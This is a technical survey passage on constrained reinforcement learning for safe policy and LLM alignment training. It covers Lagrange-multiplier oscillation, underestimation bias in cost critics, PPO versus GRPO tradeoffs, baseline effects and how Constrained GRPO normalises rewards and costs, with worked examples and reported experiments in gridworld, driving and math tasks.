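Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give a small example in which a policy chooses between two actions. The first has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The average safety score must not be negative, so the probability $p$ of the first action may be at most 0.3. A weak KL penalty, of strength 0.05, pulls the policy toward a reference policy with $p=0.3$. The solution is $p=0.3$ with a multiplier of 1, because the reward plus the multiplier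 times the safety score is then 0.3 for both actions.

With step sizes of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, ordinary training repeats two updates, each using the other's previous value:

$$\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\;\leftarrow\;\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}+0.6\,\big(1-\lambda-\text{KL term}\big),\qquad \lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\lambda+0.6\,(p-0.3)\big)$$

The KL term is 0.05 times the distance between the current and reference log-odds. Suppose training starts at the reference policy with $\lambda=0$:

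| Step | Probability of the first action | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 11 | 0.32 | 2.31 |
| 18 | 0.01 | 1.47 |

At step 6 the multiplier is close to its correct value, but the policy is far over the limit. At step 11 the policy is almost correct, but the multiplier is more than twice as high as it should be, and $p$ falls nearly to zero. The swings do not die out, because close to the solution each step increases the distance from it by about 2% on average. Li and colleagues also found that ordinary training kept oscillating in their simulation. Although the objective never changes, a developer who stops such a run gets either a policy that far exceeds the limit or an overly cautious one, depending on the step.

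Even the order of the two updates matters. If the multiplier update uses the new value of $p$ instead of the old one, the distance shrinks by about 1.5% per step, so the process converges slowly. Two programmers could easily choose different orders and both describe their code as the standard method.

Li and colleagues propose an optimistic update, which predicts where the policy and the multiplier are heading and corrects each step to match. It converged to the solution in the two-action example. They also prove that the final policy converges when the method can represent any probability distribution. For a policy with limited parameters, such as a neural network, their assumptions guarantee convergence only to a neighborhood of the solution. For the multiplier, their practical version replaces the current violation $e_t$ with $2e_t-e_{t-1}$, which is the violation plus its latest change.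 Over time, these changes sum to the current violation, so the optimistic rule is integral plus proportional control with equal gains. This is close to what Stooke and colleagues proposed, except that Li and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the multiplier.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that training with either ordinary or PID multipliers still oscillates and often breaks the cost limit. Their replacement uses a different controller from engineering and includes both older rules as special cases. It reduced violations by up to 74%, though the typical reduction may be smaller.

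Li and colleagues also tested the optimistic rule on a language model with 7 billion parameters, using PPO, a learned reward for helpfulness and a learned cost for harm. They chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable, so the test doesn't measure how often the problem arises at normal settings. At those step sizes, the model trained with the optimistic rule met the safety constraint and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety than the model trained with the ordinary rule.

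## Learned critics and baselines in cost estimation

Most constrained algorithms train a second critic to predict future cost. On-policy methods such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learn only from episodes that the current policy has just produced. They use the cost critic to compute the cost advantage, but they usually compare the measured cost of finished episodes with the limit. Off-policy methods reuse data from earlier policies, so they need fewer new episodes, and they often compare the critic's prediction with the limit instead. A bad cost critic therefore distorts the policy's gradient in both kinds of method, and in many off-policy methods it also distorts the Lagrange multiplier.

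### Why the lowest cost estimate is too low

Suppose that action A has a true future cost of 10 and action B a true cost of 11. The critic's error on each is +2 or −2 with equal probability, independently, so each estimate is right on average. A policy that picks the action with the lower estimate faces four equally likely cases:

| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Choice | Predicted cost | True cost |
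|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | A | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | 13 | A | 8 | 10 |
| 12 | 9 | B | 9 | 11 |
| 12 | 13 | A | 12 | 10 |
| **Average** | | | **9.25** | **10.25** |

The average prediction is 9.25, although neither action costs less than 10, because choosing the minimum favors whichever estimate happens to be too low. The error grows with more actions. With ten actions that all truly cost 10, the expected minimum drops to about 8.

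A reward critic errs in the opposite direction, because a policy that seeks high predicted reward selects actions whose reward is overestimated, but the consequences differ. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that inaccurate reward estimates can still improve a policy as long as they rank the actions correctly. Adding 5 to every reward estimate, for example, doesn't change which action looks best. Subtracting 5 from every cost estimate doesn't change the ranking either, but it can make a policy that violates the cost limit appear to comply, because the limit is a fixed number. If the limit in the example is 10, the policy could meet it by always choosing A. Instead, its true average cost is 10.25, and a multiplier that relies on the prediction of 9.25 falls when it should rise.

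The error can also build up, because critics usually learn from targets that include their own prediction for the next state. An underestimate in one state therefore lowers the estimates for the states that lead to it. If selection lowered every next-state prediction by 0.1, the total error would approach 9.9 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Practical algorithms usually shift the policy a little toward actions with low predicted cost instead of taking an exact minimum over actions. They do this only while the multiplier is above zero or the policy is over the limit. The effect could therefore be much smaller than in the table, and researchers have had to measure it.

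### Measuring and correcting the error

Wu and colleagues measured the cost critic's accuracy in SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, a popular off-policy algorithm. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes and compared the average cost with the critic's prediction. In both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

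Their correction trains several cost critics, which differ only in their initial weights, and replaces the single prediction with an upper confidence bound:

$$\hat Q_C^{\text{UCB}}=\operatorname{mean}(\hat Q_C^{1},\dots,\hat Q_C^{E})+k\cdot\operatorname{sd}(\hat Q_C^{1},\dots,\hat Q_C^{E})$$

Suppose the limit is 25 and four critics predict 21, 23, 25 and 27. Their mean is 24, which meets the limit. Their standard deviation is about 2.2, so with $k=0.5$ the bound is 25.1, and the multiplier rises instead of falling.

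Larger values of $k$, a setting in the critic, generally lowered the cost, but too large a value also reduced the reward. With $k=0$, violations were significantly more common, and in two navigation tasks training never produced a policy that met the limit. The reward and cost functions and the limit were the same throughout, so the choice of $k$ determined whether the constraint held.

Wu and colleagues also tested their full method, which adds a penalty to dampen oscillation, on a real advertising platform with a constraint on advertisers' return on investment. In the last two of four weekly deployments, the method violated the constraint in 18.2% and 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and it brought in more than twice as much in payments. The methods differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the critic alone.

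On-policy methods can underestimate cost even though they train on fresh data. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. They estimated the true cost from various states by averaging over 1,000 episodes under the current policy, and found that both methods' critics consistently predicted too little cost in several environments. This may help explain why CPO exceeded the cost limit so often in Safety-Gymnasium.

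How a critic's errors are distributed across states matters more here than their average size. An advantage depends on differences between predictions, so predictions that are too low by the same amount everywhere do little damage to an on-policy gradient, but predictions that are too low mainly in dangerous states make entering those states look safer than it is.

Gao and colleagues' correction, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), targets those states. It stores unsafe states that the previous policy visited and charges an extra cost when the current state resembles them:

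$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{10 nearest}}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}}\,,\qquad \xi=0.001$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the distance between the current state and a stored state, after a random projection has compressed both. An exact match adds 1 to the sum, while a stored state at distance 0.1 adds 0.09. MICE normalizes the result and multiplies it by a weight that increases when the critic underestimates the costs of sampled episodes and decreases when it overestimates them. A discount makes the extra cost fade as training goes on.

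Gao and colleagues used six seeds, 10 million steps and a limit of 25, and they present the results as learning curves without a table of final values. They report that adding MICE to CPO or PID Lagrangian significantly reduced violations and left rewards about the same or higher. In the velocity tasks, MICE stayed within the limit throughout training. Where the original algorithm got higher rewards, as CPO did in CarGoal1, it had exceeded the limit. The critic's error also moved close to zero.

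Gao and colleagues compared MICE with a simpler method that trains two cost critics and uses the higher of their predictions. The simpler method reduced the underestimation of cost but did not eliminate it, which they attribute to a remaining correlation between the two networks.

MICE also counts the extra cost toward the limit. Its worst-case guarantee is CPO's bound minus the total extra cost, so the policy effectively trains under a stricter limit, which may explain some of the improvement. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing the extra cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Rewards fell, and the constant 5 led to more violations than the constant 3, so adding a uniform extra cost did not reproduce the benefit. Running plain CPO with a lower limit would have tested this more directly.

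### Learning from a fixed dataset

In ordinary training, the critic eventually corrects an underestimate because the policy tries the action and incurs the cost, although the violation has then already happened. Offline reinforcement learning removes this correction because the policy learns entirely from a fixed dataset. If the critic underestimates the cost of an action that the dataset doesn't contain, no later episode will correct the error, and the policy may choose that action after deployment.

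Offline methods therefore tend to make the cost critic deliberately pessimistic. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, use an upper confidence bound over several cost critics, much as Wu and colleagues did. They also keep the policy close to the one that produced the data, and they prove a limit on how much its cost can increase. If the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $\epsilon$ in both directions, the increase is at most

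$$\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma\,\epsilon_{\text{adv}})\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of one step and $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ depends on the cost advantages. The bound is very loose at common settings. With $\gamma=0.99$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, it is about 1,414 even if $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is zero, whereas the highest possible discounted cost is 100. In practice the protection has to come from the critic and from staying near the data. Guo and colleagues report that their method consistently met cost limits on an offline benchmark.

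*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies pessimism more selectively. It requires the cost critic's average prediction to stay above a chosen threshold both for actions known to be unsafe and for actions outside the dataset. Otherwise, the critic fits the data as usual. The policy then avoids both kinds of action, so overestimating their cost does little harm unless some of them were safe and rewarding.

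### Estimating cost from samples or from the critic

A developer could also skip the critic and compare only measured costs with the limit. This is easy when episodes finish between updates, but fast simulators now let developers run thousands of environments in parallel and update the policy after a few steps in each. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) used ten steps per update. When they reused the cost of the latest finished episode, CPO ended with an average cost of 55 in PointGoal and 66 in CarGoal, against a limit of 25.

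Their solution starts groups of environments at different points in the episode, so that each batch covers a whole episode in short pieces. The cost estimate can then come from samples, by adding up the measured costs of the pieces, or from the critic, by averaging its predictions over the same states. Lim and Yoo ran both versions with and without a safety margin, which the algorithm adds to the estimate before comparing it with the limit. Each cell gives reward, then cost, averaged over eight seeds:

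| Task and number of environments | Samples | Critic | Samples with margin | Critic with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, 2,000 | 14.6 / 27.1 | 15.3 / 29.6 | 7.6 / 13.9 | 13.4 / 24.5 |
| PointGoal, 4,000 | 17.3 / 26.3 | 19.3 / 29.6 | 13.4 / 20.0 | 17.4 / 24.6 |
| PointGoal, 8,000 | 21.2 / 27.0 | 21.5 / 27.8 | 18.8 / 21.2 | 20.6 / 26.9 |
| CarGoal, 2,000 | 25.1 / 28.6 | 26.1 / 28.8 | 18.5 / 14.4 | 22.7 / 22.2 |
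| CarGoal, 4,000 | 27.6 / 26.9 | 30.2 / 29.9 | 24.4 / 18.4 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
| CarGoal, 8,000 | 32.2 / 26.5 | 32.7 / 29.8 | 29.6 / 21.1 | 31.2 / 26.4 |

The critic version had a higher cost and a higher reward than the sampled version in all twelve comparisons. Every run without a margin exceeded the cost limit. With a margin, the sampled version always met the limit, while the critic version exceeded it in three of six cases. But with 2,000 environments and a margin, both versions met the limit, and the critic version earned almost twice as much reward in PointGoal.

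The margin explains part of this pattern. It grows with the variation between environments, and an estimate that extrapolates from ten measured steps varies a lot, so the sampled version gets a large margin. The critic's predictions seem to vary less, since the margin changed the results less. But predictions that vary little can still be wrong, and Lim and Yoo acknowledge that their margin does not account for the critic's error. The higher costs are consistent with underestimation, but Lim and Yoo did not measure the critic's bias directly.

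### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

The tradeoff between a critic's bias and the noise of samples also affects reward estimates. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied this tradeoff in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They measured only task performance, and no run had a safety cost or a cost limit, so any conclusion about safety from these runs is an inference.

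Their analysis looks at the direction of the gradient estimate, because common weight-update rules such as AdamW largely cancel its size. Let $g$ be the true policy gradient and $\hat g$ the estimate from one sampled response or episode. Alignment, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between $g$ and the average estimate, so it equals 1 when the estimate points the right way on average. The noise scale, $\nu$, is the variance of the estimate divided by the squared length of its average. With $B$ samples per batch, the expected cosine between the batch's gradient and the true one is approximately

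$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise term but cannot raise the expected cosine above the alignment $c$. Suppose that PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. With 128 samples, the expected cosine is 0.36 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. With 16,384 samples, it is 0.79 for PPO and 0.94 for GRPO. The two are equal at a batch size of about 2,170.

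Wei and colleagues tested this in two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter one as an agent carrying out tasks in a computer terminal. The rest of the training objective was the same for PPO and GRPO. The researchers varied how much PPO relied on its critic by changing $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$. At the first token of a long response, the actual reward receives less than 0.01% of the weight with heavy reliance on the critic, 14% with moderate reliance and 51% with light reliance.

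In the table, "GRPO ahead" means GRPO led at the given batch size and every larger one. "Level" means PPO no longer led at that size or any larger one, and the two methods tied at the largest.

| Setting | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, moderate reliance | PPO, light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
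| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Level at 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
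| Terminal agent | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

The gaps in the language tasks were moderate. With a batch size of 512, the terminal agent scored 32.9 with GRPO and up to 38.8 with PPO. All three methods scored about 39 when the batch size was 2,048. These runs used a single training seed, so they don't show how much the results vary between runs.

The mathematics results, from three seeds, also qualify Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that relying more on the critic lowered the reward. PPO with heavy reliance on the critic beat GRPO by 1.4 points at a batch size of 16 but trailed it by 1.2 points at 4,096, so an experiment at only one batch size could have favored either method.

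To check the explanation, Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient in the control tasks from about two million episodes. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment with this gradient than GRPO, and a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200, which fits its need for larger batches in longer tasks. The control runs used Dr. GRPO, and the researchers did not repeat this check for the language runs, which used standard GRPO.

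If the same tradeoff applies to costs, a critic should be the better choice when harms are rare, even at fairly large batch sizes. When 1% of responses to each prompt are harmful, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no harmful response, and those groups contribute nothing to GRPO's estimate of the cost gradient. A critic can use information from other prompts. But rare costs also make critics harder to train. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why, on one task, even their upper confidence bound did not overestimate cost early in training.

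Alignment is also an incomplete measure for costs. If a critic estimates every cost at half its true value, the direction of the cost gradient is still correct, but a policy that appears to be at the limit is actually at twice the limit. A version of the study for safety would need to record the error in the size of the cost estimates too.

### Baselines with the same average gradient

The formula above describes a gradient estimate by its average and variance. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that two baselines can produce the same average and variance but still lead to different policies.

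Their simplest example has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The algorithm is the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient according to how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. TRPO and CPO use approximations of it. If the policy chooses the better action with probability $p$ and the baseline is $b$, the log-odds of the better action change in proportion to $(1-b)/p$ after the better action and $b/(1-p)$ after the worse one. The average change is

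$$p\cdot\frac{1-b}{p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{b}{1-p}=1$$

for any baseline. At $p=0.5$, three baselines give these updates:

| Baseline | After the better action | After the worse action | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +4 | −2 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | +4 | 1 | 9 |

With a baseline of −1, whichever action the policy samples becomes more likely, so after a few early samples of the worse action, the policy may never sample the better one again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. With a baseline of 2, the sampled action becomes less likely, so the policy keeps sampling the alternative.

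They prove that with a fixed negative baseline, the policy has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever. They also simulated a baseline of −1, with 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the worse action was 5% at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. This is a permanent version of route two from the background section, because a run that has stopped sampling the better action does not recover with longer training.

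Minimizing the variance doesn't always prevent this. In a second example, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy starts with a 0.6% probability of choosing the best one. The baseline with the lowest variance can fall below 0.7. Sampling the second-best action then reinforces it, and some runs converged to that action. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 raises the probability of the best action at every step, whichever action the policy samples. Such a baseline guarantees convergence to the best action despite its higher variance.

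The effect also appeared in a small four-room grid with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where an agent had to pass the lower-reward goals to reach the best one. Chung and colleagues compared baselines with equal variance over 50 runs. Lower baselines made the policy nearly deterministic sooner, and with the lowest one the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), proves that the natural policy gradient converges to the best policy when the baseline is the policy's expected reward. The variance remains unbounded even with this baseline, so reduced variance can't explain the benefit, which the paper attributes to less aggressive updates.

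These results probably overstate the baseline's effect in large training runs. Averaging many samples brings each update closer to its expected value, which is the same for every baseline. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient converges to the better action in the two-action example, although in practice the policy can stay near the worse one for a long time.

Neither paper studied costs, but the same reasoning suggests that underestimating them can have opposite effects in different algorithms. Suppose the average future cost is 10, the critic predicts 8 and the multiplier is 1. If the critic serves only as a baseline, with $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}=1$, a typical action appears to cost 2 more than expected. Training then makes whatever action the policy has just taken less likely, which is the less committal behavior. With a lower $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$, the critic's errors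 also bias the gradient, and actions that lead to states with underestimated costs look safer than they are.

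## Constrained GRPO: normalizing rewards and costs together or apart

GRPO needs no critic for cost, because it can compare each response's cost with the costs of the other responses in its group. When a run has both a reward and a cost, the trainer must combine the two scores and divide by a standard deviation, and the order of these steps affects the result. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They argue that combining the scores first distorts the tradeoff the Lagrange multiplier is supposed to set, and they recommend normalizing each score separately before combining them.

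### The two constructions

Let $R_i$ be the reward of response $i$ and $C_i$ its cost, which is 1 if the response violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The reward has weight $\lambda_R$ and the cost has weight $\lambda$. Girgis and colleagues make the weights add up to 1, so the weight on reward falls when the multiplier rises. Normalizing together means forming a combined score $S_i=\lambda_R R_i-\lambda C_i$ and then applying the usual GRPO step:

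$$A_i^{\text{together}}=\frac{S_i-\bar S}{\sigma_S}$$

Normalizing apart means standardizing the reward and the cost first:

$$A_i^{\text{apart}}=\lambda_R\,Z_{R,i}-\lambda\,Z_{C,i},\qquad Z_{R,i}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R},\quad Z_{C,i}=\frac{C_i-\bar C}{\sigma_C}$$

The first formula can also be written in terms of $Z_R$ and $Z_C$:

$$A_i^{\text{together}}=\frac{\lambda_R\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{R,i}-\frac{\lambda\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{C,i}$$

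The two fractions are the effective weights: each is the chosen weight times the standard deviation of its own component, divided by the standard deviation of the mixture. The shared denominator depends on both weights and on how often reward and violation occur together:

$$\sigma_S^2=\lambda_R^2\sigma_R^2+\lambda^2\sigma_C^2-2\lambda_R\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(R,C)$$

Suppose that a group has eight responses, of which four succeed, and that one of the successful responses violates the constraint. Let both weights be 1. Then $\sigma_R=0.5$, $\sigma_C=0.331$ and $\sigma_S=0.484$, and the advantages are:

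| Response | Number in group | Mean subtracted, no division | Together | Apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without violation | 3 | 0.625 | 1.291 | 1.378 |
| Success with violation | 1 | −0.375 | −0.775 | −1.646 |
| Failure without violation | 4 | −0.375 | −0.775 | −0.622 |

With equal weights, a success that breaks the rule and a harmless failure both have a combined score of 0, so normalizing together gives them the same advantage. Normalizing apart penalizes the rule-breaking success more than twice as much as the failure, because it divides the cost by 0.331 and the reward by 0.5. This has the same effect as raising the multiplier from 1 to 1.51.

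Normalizing reward and cost together gives them effective weights of 1.03 and 0.68, although the chosen weights are equal. Girgis and colleagues call this kind of gap distortion. But these effective weights apply to standardized scores. In the original scores, normalizing together keeps the one-to-one tradeoff, while normalizing apart changes it.

### Where the distortion comes from

Let $\psi_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response $i$, and let $N_R$ and $N_C$ be the group averages of $(R_i-\bar R)\psi_i$ and $(C_i-\bar C)\psi_i$. Leaving clipping aside, the contribution of one group under the first construction is

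$$g^{\text{together}}=\frac{\lambda_R N_R-\lambda N_C}{\sigma_S}$$

The numerator is the group's estimate of the original Lagrangian gradient, up to the constant factor that Dr. GRPO also has. As with a single reward, the division changes its length but not its direction. Girgis and colleagues reach a different conclusion by asking how the gradient responds to a change in the multiplier. With the other weight held fixed, their formula amounts to

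$$\frac{\partial g^{\text{together}}}{\partial\lambda}=-\frac{N_C}{\sigma_S}+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S,C)}{\sigma_S^2}\,g^{\text{together}}$$

The second term is parallel to the gradient itself, so it only makes the update longer or shorter. They read it as a coupling that changes the relative weight of the reward and of any other constraints, but the ratio of two effective weights doesn't contain $\sigma_S$. If the violation in the example had occurred in one of the failures, $\sigma_S$ would be 0.696 and the effective weights would fall to 0.72 and 0.48, but their ratio would still be 0.66.

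The problem appears when a batch contains several groups, because each has its own $\sigma_S$. The extreme case is a group where every response earns the same reward and only the cost varies. Then $\sigma_S=\lambda\sigma_C$, and the multiplier cancels. The next table gives the advantage of the one violating response in a group of eight successes, with a reward weight of 1:

| Multiplier | No division | Together | Apart |
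|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −2.65 | −0.03 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −2.65 | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.88 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| 10 | −8.75 | −2.65 | −26.46 |

Another group in the same batch has four successes and no violations. Each success in it has an advantage of 0.5 without division and 1 under either form of normalization. The multiplier should determine how much the first group counts relative to this one, but if the trainer normalizes rewards and costs together, the multiplier has no effect on that balance unless it is exactly zero.

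Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed this cancellation with a small bonus instead of a safety cost. Language-model agents did household tasks in a text-based simulator and earned the bonus for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed at the task, the bonus could account for most of the remaining differences between attempts, and normalization scaled these differences up to full size. With bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the amplified advantages were all between 7 and 9, with no trend, and the success rate always ended at 1% or less. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of runs without the bonus.

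Likewise, if no response in a group violates a constraint, or all of them do, only the reward varies and $\lambda_R$ cancels. Normalizing rewards and costs together can therefore make a policy too cautious if many groups tie on reward, or too bold if many tie on cost. The mix of groups also changes as the policy learns, so the effective tradeoff can change even if the weights stay fixed.

Normalizing rewards and costs separately avoids the cancellation but gives extra weight to prompts where violations are rare. The background section's result for binary rewards implies that training with large groups minimizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the probability of a violation on a given prompt. A small reduction in $p$ then counts about five times as much on a prompt with a 1% violation rate as on one with a 50% rate. The multiplier can bring the average violation rate to the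 limit, but it scales the cost on every prompt by the same number, so it can't correct this uneven weighting. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not ensure "exact preservation of the original unnormalized Lagrangian objective". They defend it as the more stable of the two methods, a claim that has to be tested by experiment.

### Lava and batteries in a gridworld

In their first experiment, Girgis and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent had to reach a random goal. One-fifth of the tiles were lava, and stepping on lava incurred a cost. The agent's battery lost 5% of its charge at every step, and letting it drop below 10% incurred a second cost. The limit on each cost was 0.01. They trained each version for 512,000 episodes, in groups of eight, with five random seeds.

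When rewards and costs were normalized together, both violation rates dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. When they were normalized apart, the violation rates rose toward the limits, and results varied less between seeds. In a related run with a looser battery limit of 0.1, the agent trained on the combined score often failed to reach the goal.

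Both constructions met the limits in the main experiment, and the one that Girgis and colleagues reject had fewer violations. They object that its agent gave up reward to be safer than the limits required. A developer who sets a 1% limit and cares about the reward would agree, but one who chose 1% as a compromise and would prefer fewer violations might not.

A second test with fixed weights suggests the cause. Girgis and colleagues tried nine weights on lava, from 0 to 1. With the combined score, even the smallest nonzero weight, 0.01, reduced visits to lava nearly to the minimum. Normalizing rewards and costs separately made visits decline gradually as the weight increased. Cancellation would produce this difference, since the agent earns a reward only at the goal and many early groups probably contained no success.

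### Driving with fixed and learned weights

The driving experiment shows the opposite failure. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads camera images and writes a planned path for the next four seconds. They tested it on the difficult part of NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark. Stage 1 of the test has 450 real scenes, and Stage 2 has 5,462 synthetic ones in which the car must correct a disturbed starting position or heading.

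The main reward averaged progress along the route, time to collision, comfort and lane keeping. Three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The benchmark's overall score for a scene is an average much like the main reward, multiplied by pass-or-fail marks for these three rules and for obeying traffic lights, so breaking any one rule reduces the score to zero.

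Girgis and colleagues ran both constructions with two sets of fixed weights as well as with learned multipliers. These are the Stage 1 results:

| Weights | Construction | On drivable area | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on each component | Together | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| 0.25 on each component | Apart | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| 0.8 on drivable area, 0.05 on main reward | Together | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.463 |
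| 0.8 on drivable area, 0.05 on main reward | Apart | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Learned | Together | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Learned | Apart | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

The results with fixed weights give the clearest evidence that the combined score weakens a developer's control. When Girgis and colleagues normalized rewards and costs together, raising the weight on the drivable area from 0.25 to 0.8 and cutting the weight on the main reward to 0.05 barely changed the policy. With separate normalization, the same change improved compliance by 10 points and reduced progress by 6.

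Learned multipliers narrowed the gap in the overall Stage 1 score but did not remove the problem. In the run that normalized rewards and costs together, the drivable-area multiplier rose nearly to its maximum of 1 and the weight on the main reward approached zero. Yet compliance stayed below the limit, and progress kept increasing for a long time. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the components' different scales. A more specific explanation is that when all 16 paths in a group scored the same on the constraints, only the main reward varied, so normalization cancelled its tiny weight.

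### Constrained GRPO against PPO-Lagrangian in driving

Girgis and colleagues also trained with PPO-Lagrangian under the same three constraints, using $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}=0.95$. The critic was a second 3-billion-parameter model with one output for the reward and one for each cost. For an unconstrained comparison, they trained with GRPO and PPO directly on the benchmark's overall score. Each cell gives the GRPO result and then the PPO result, and the constrained GRPO runs are those that normalized rewards and costs separately.

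| Stage and training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, constrained | 0.957 / 0.986 | 0.928 / 0.891 | 0.796 / 0.721 | 0.774 / 0.737 |
| Stage 1, overall score as reward | 0.897 / 0.944 | 0.800 / 0.731 | 0.944 / 0.862 | 0.612 / 0.589 |
| Stage 2, constrained | 0.853 / 0.895 | 0.830 / 0.812 | 0.863 / 0.767 | 0.516 / 0.536 |
| Stage 2, overall score as reward | 0.749 / 0.794 | 0.759 / 0.727 | 0.979 / 0.908 | 0.381 / 0.415 |

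In Stage 1, Constrained GRPO had at-fault collisions in 4.3% of scenes (about 19) and PPO-Lagrangian in 1.4% (about 6). PPO-Lagrangian left the drivable area more often, made less progress and had a lower overall score. A developer who looked only at that score would choose Constrained GRPO, despite its having three times as many collisions. Neither method met the 99% limits on collisions and drivable area in these scenes, which were harder than the training scenes.

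Constrained GRPO has the higher overall score in Stage 1, but PPO-Lagrangian has the higher score in Stage 2. Multiplying each method's average scores on the four pass-or-fail rules roughly shows why. In Stage 1 the products are almost equal, 0.877 for Constrained GRPO and 0.872 for PPO-Lagrangian, so Constrained GRPO's extra progress puts it ahead. In Stage 2 the products are 0.626 for Constrained GRPO and 0.656 for PPO-Lagrangian, whose better collision record outweighs its slower driving.

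Without constraints, PPO and GRPO differ in the same way in every column and in both stages. PPO had fewer collisions than GRPO, left the drivable area more often, made less progress, and did better overall only in Stage 2. The order of normalization is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between Constrained GRPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The difference more likely comes from something that separates PPO from GRPO in general, such as the critic.

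The reliability of these figures is uncertain. Girgis and colleagues don't report the number of seeds or any measure of spread for the driving runs, and the overall scores differ by only 0.037 in Stage 1 and 0.020 in Stage 2. Seeing the same pattern in both stages makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation, but the stages test the same trained models, so they aren't independent runs.

### Mathematics with brevity as the reward

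The third experiment used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with an unusual objective. Girgis and colleagues made short answers the main reward and correctness a constraint. The limits on correctness were 75%, 90% and 95% for Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and two further constraints required a valid format and an integer answer 99% of the time. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on test problems and the average length in tokens:

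| Model size and limit | PPO-Lagrangian | GRPO, together | GRPO, apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, 75% | 60.4 / 347 | 64.0 / 247 | 71.2 / 293 |
| 3 billion, 90% | 64.2 / 753 | 75.1 / 335 | 80.2 / 350 |
| 7 billion, 95% | 89.1 / 328 | 73.1 / 120 | 88.7 / 257 |

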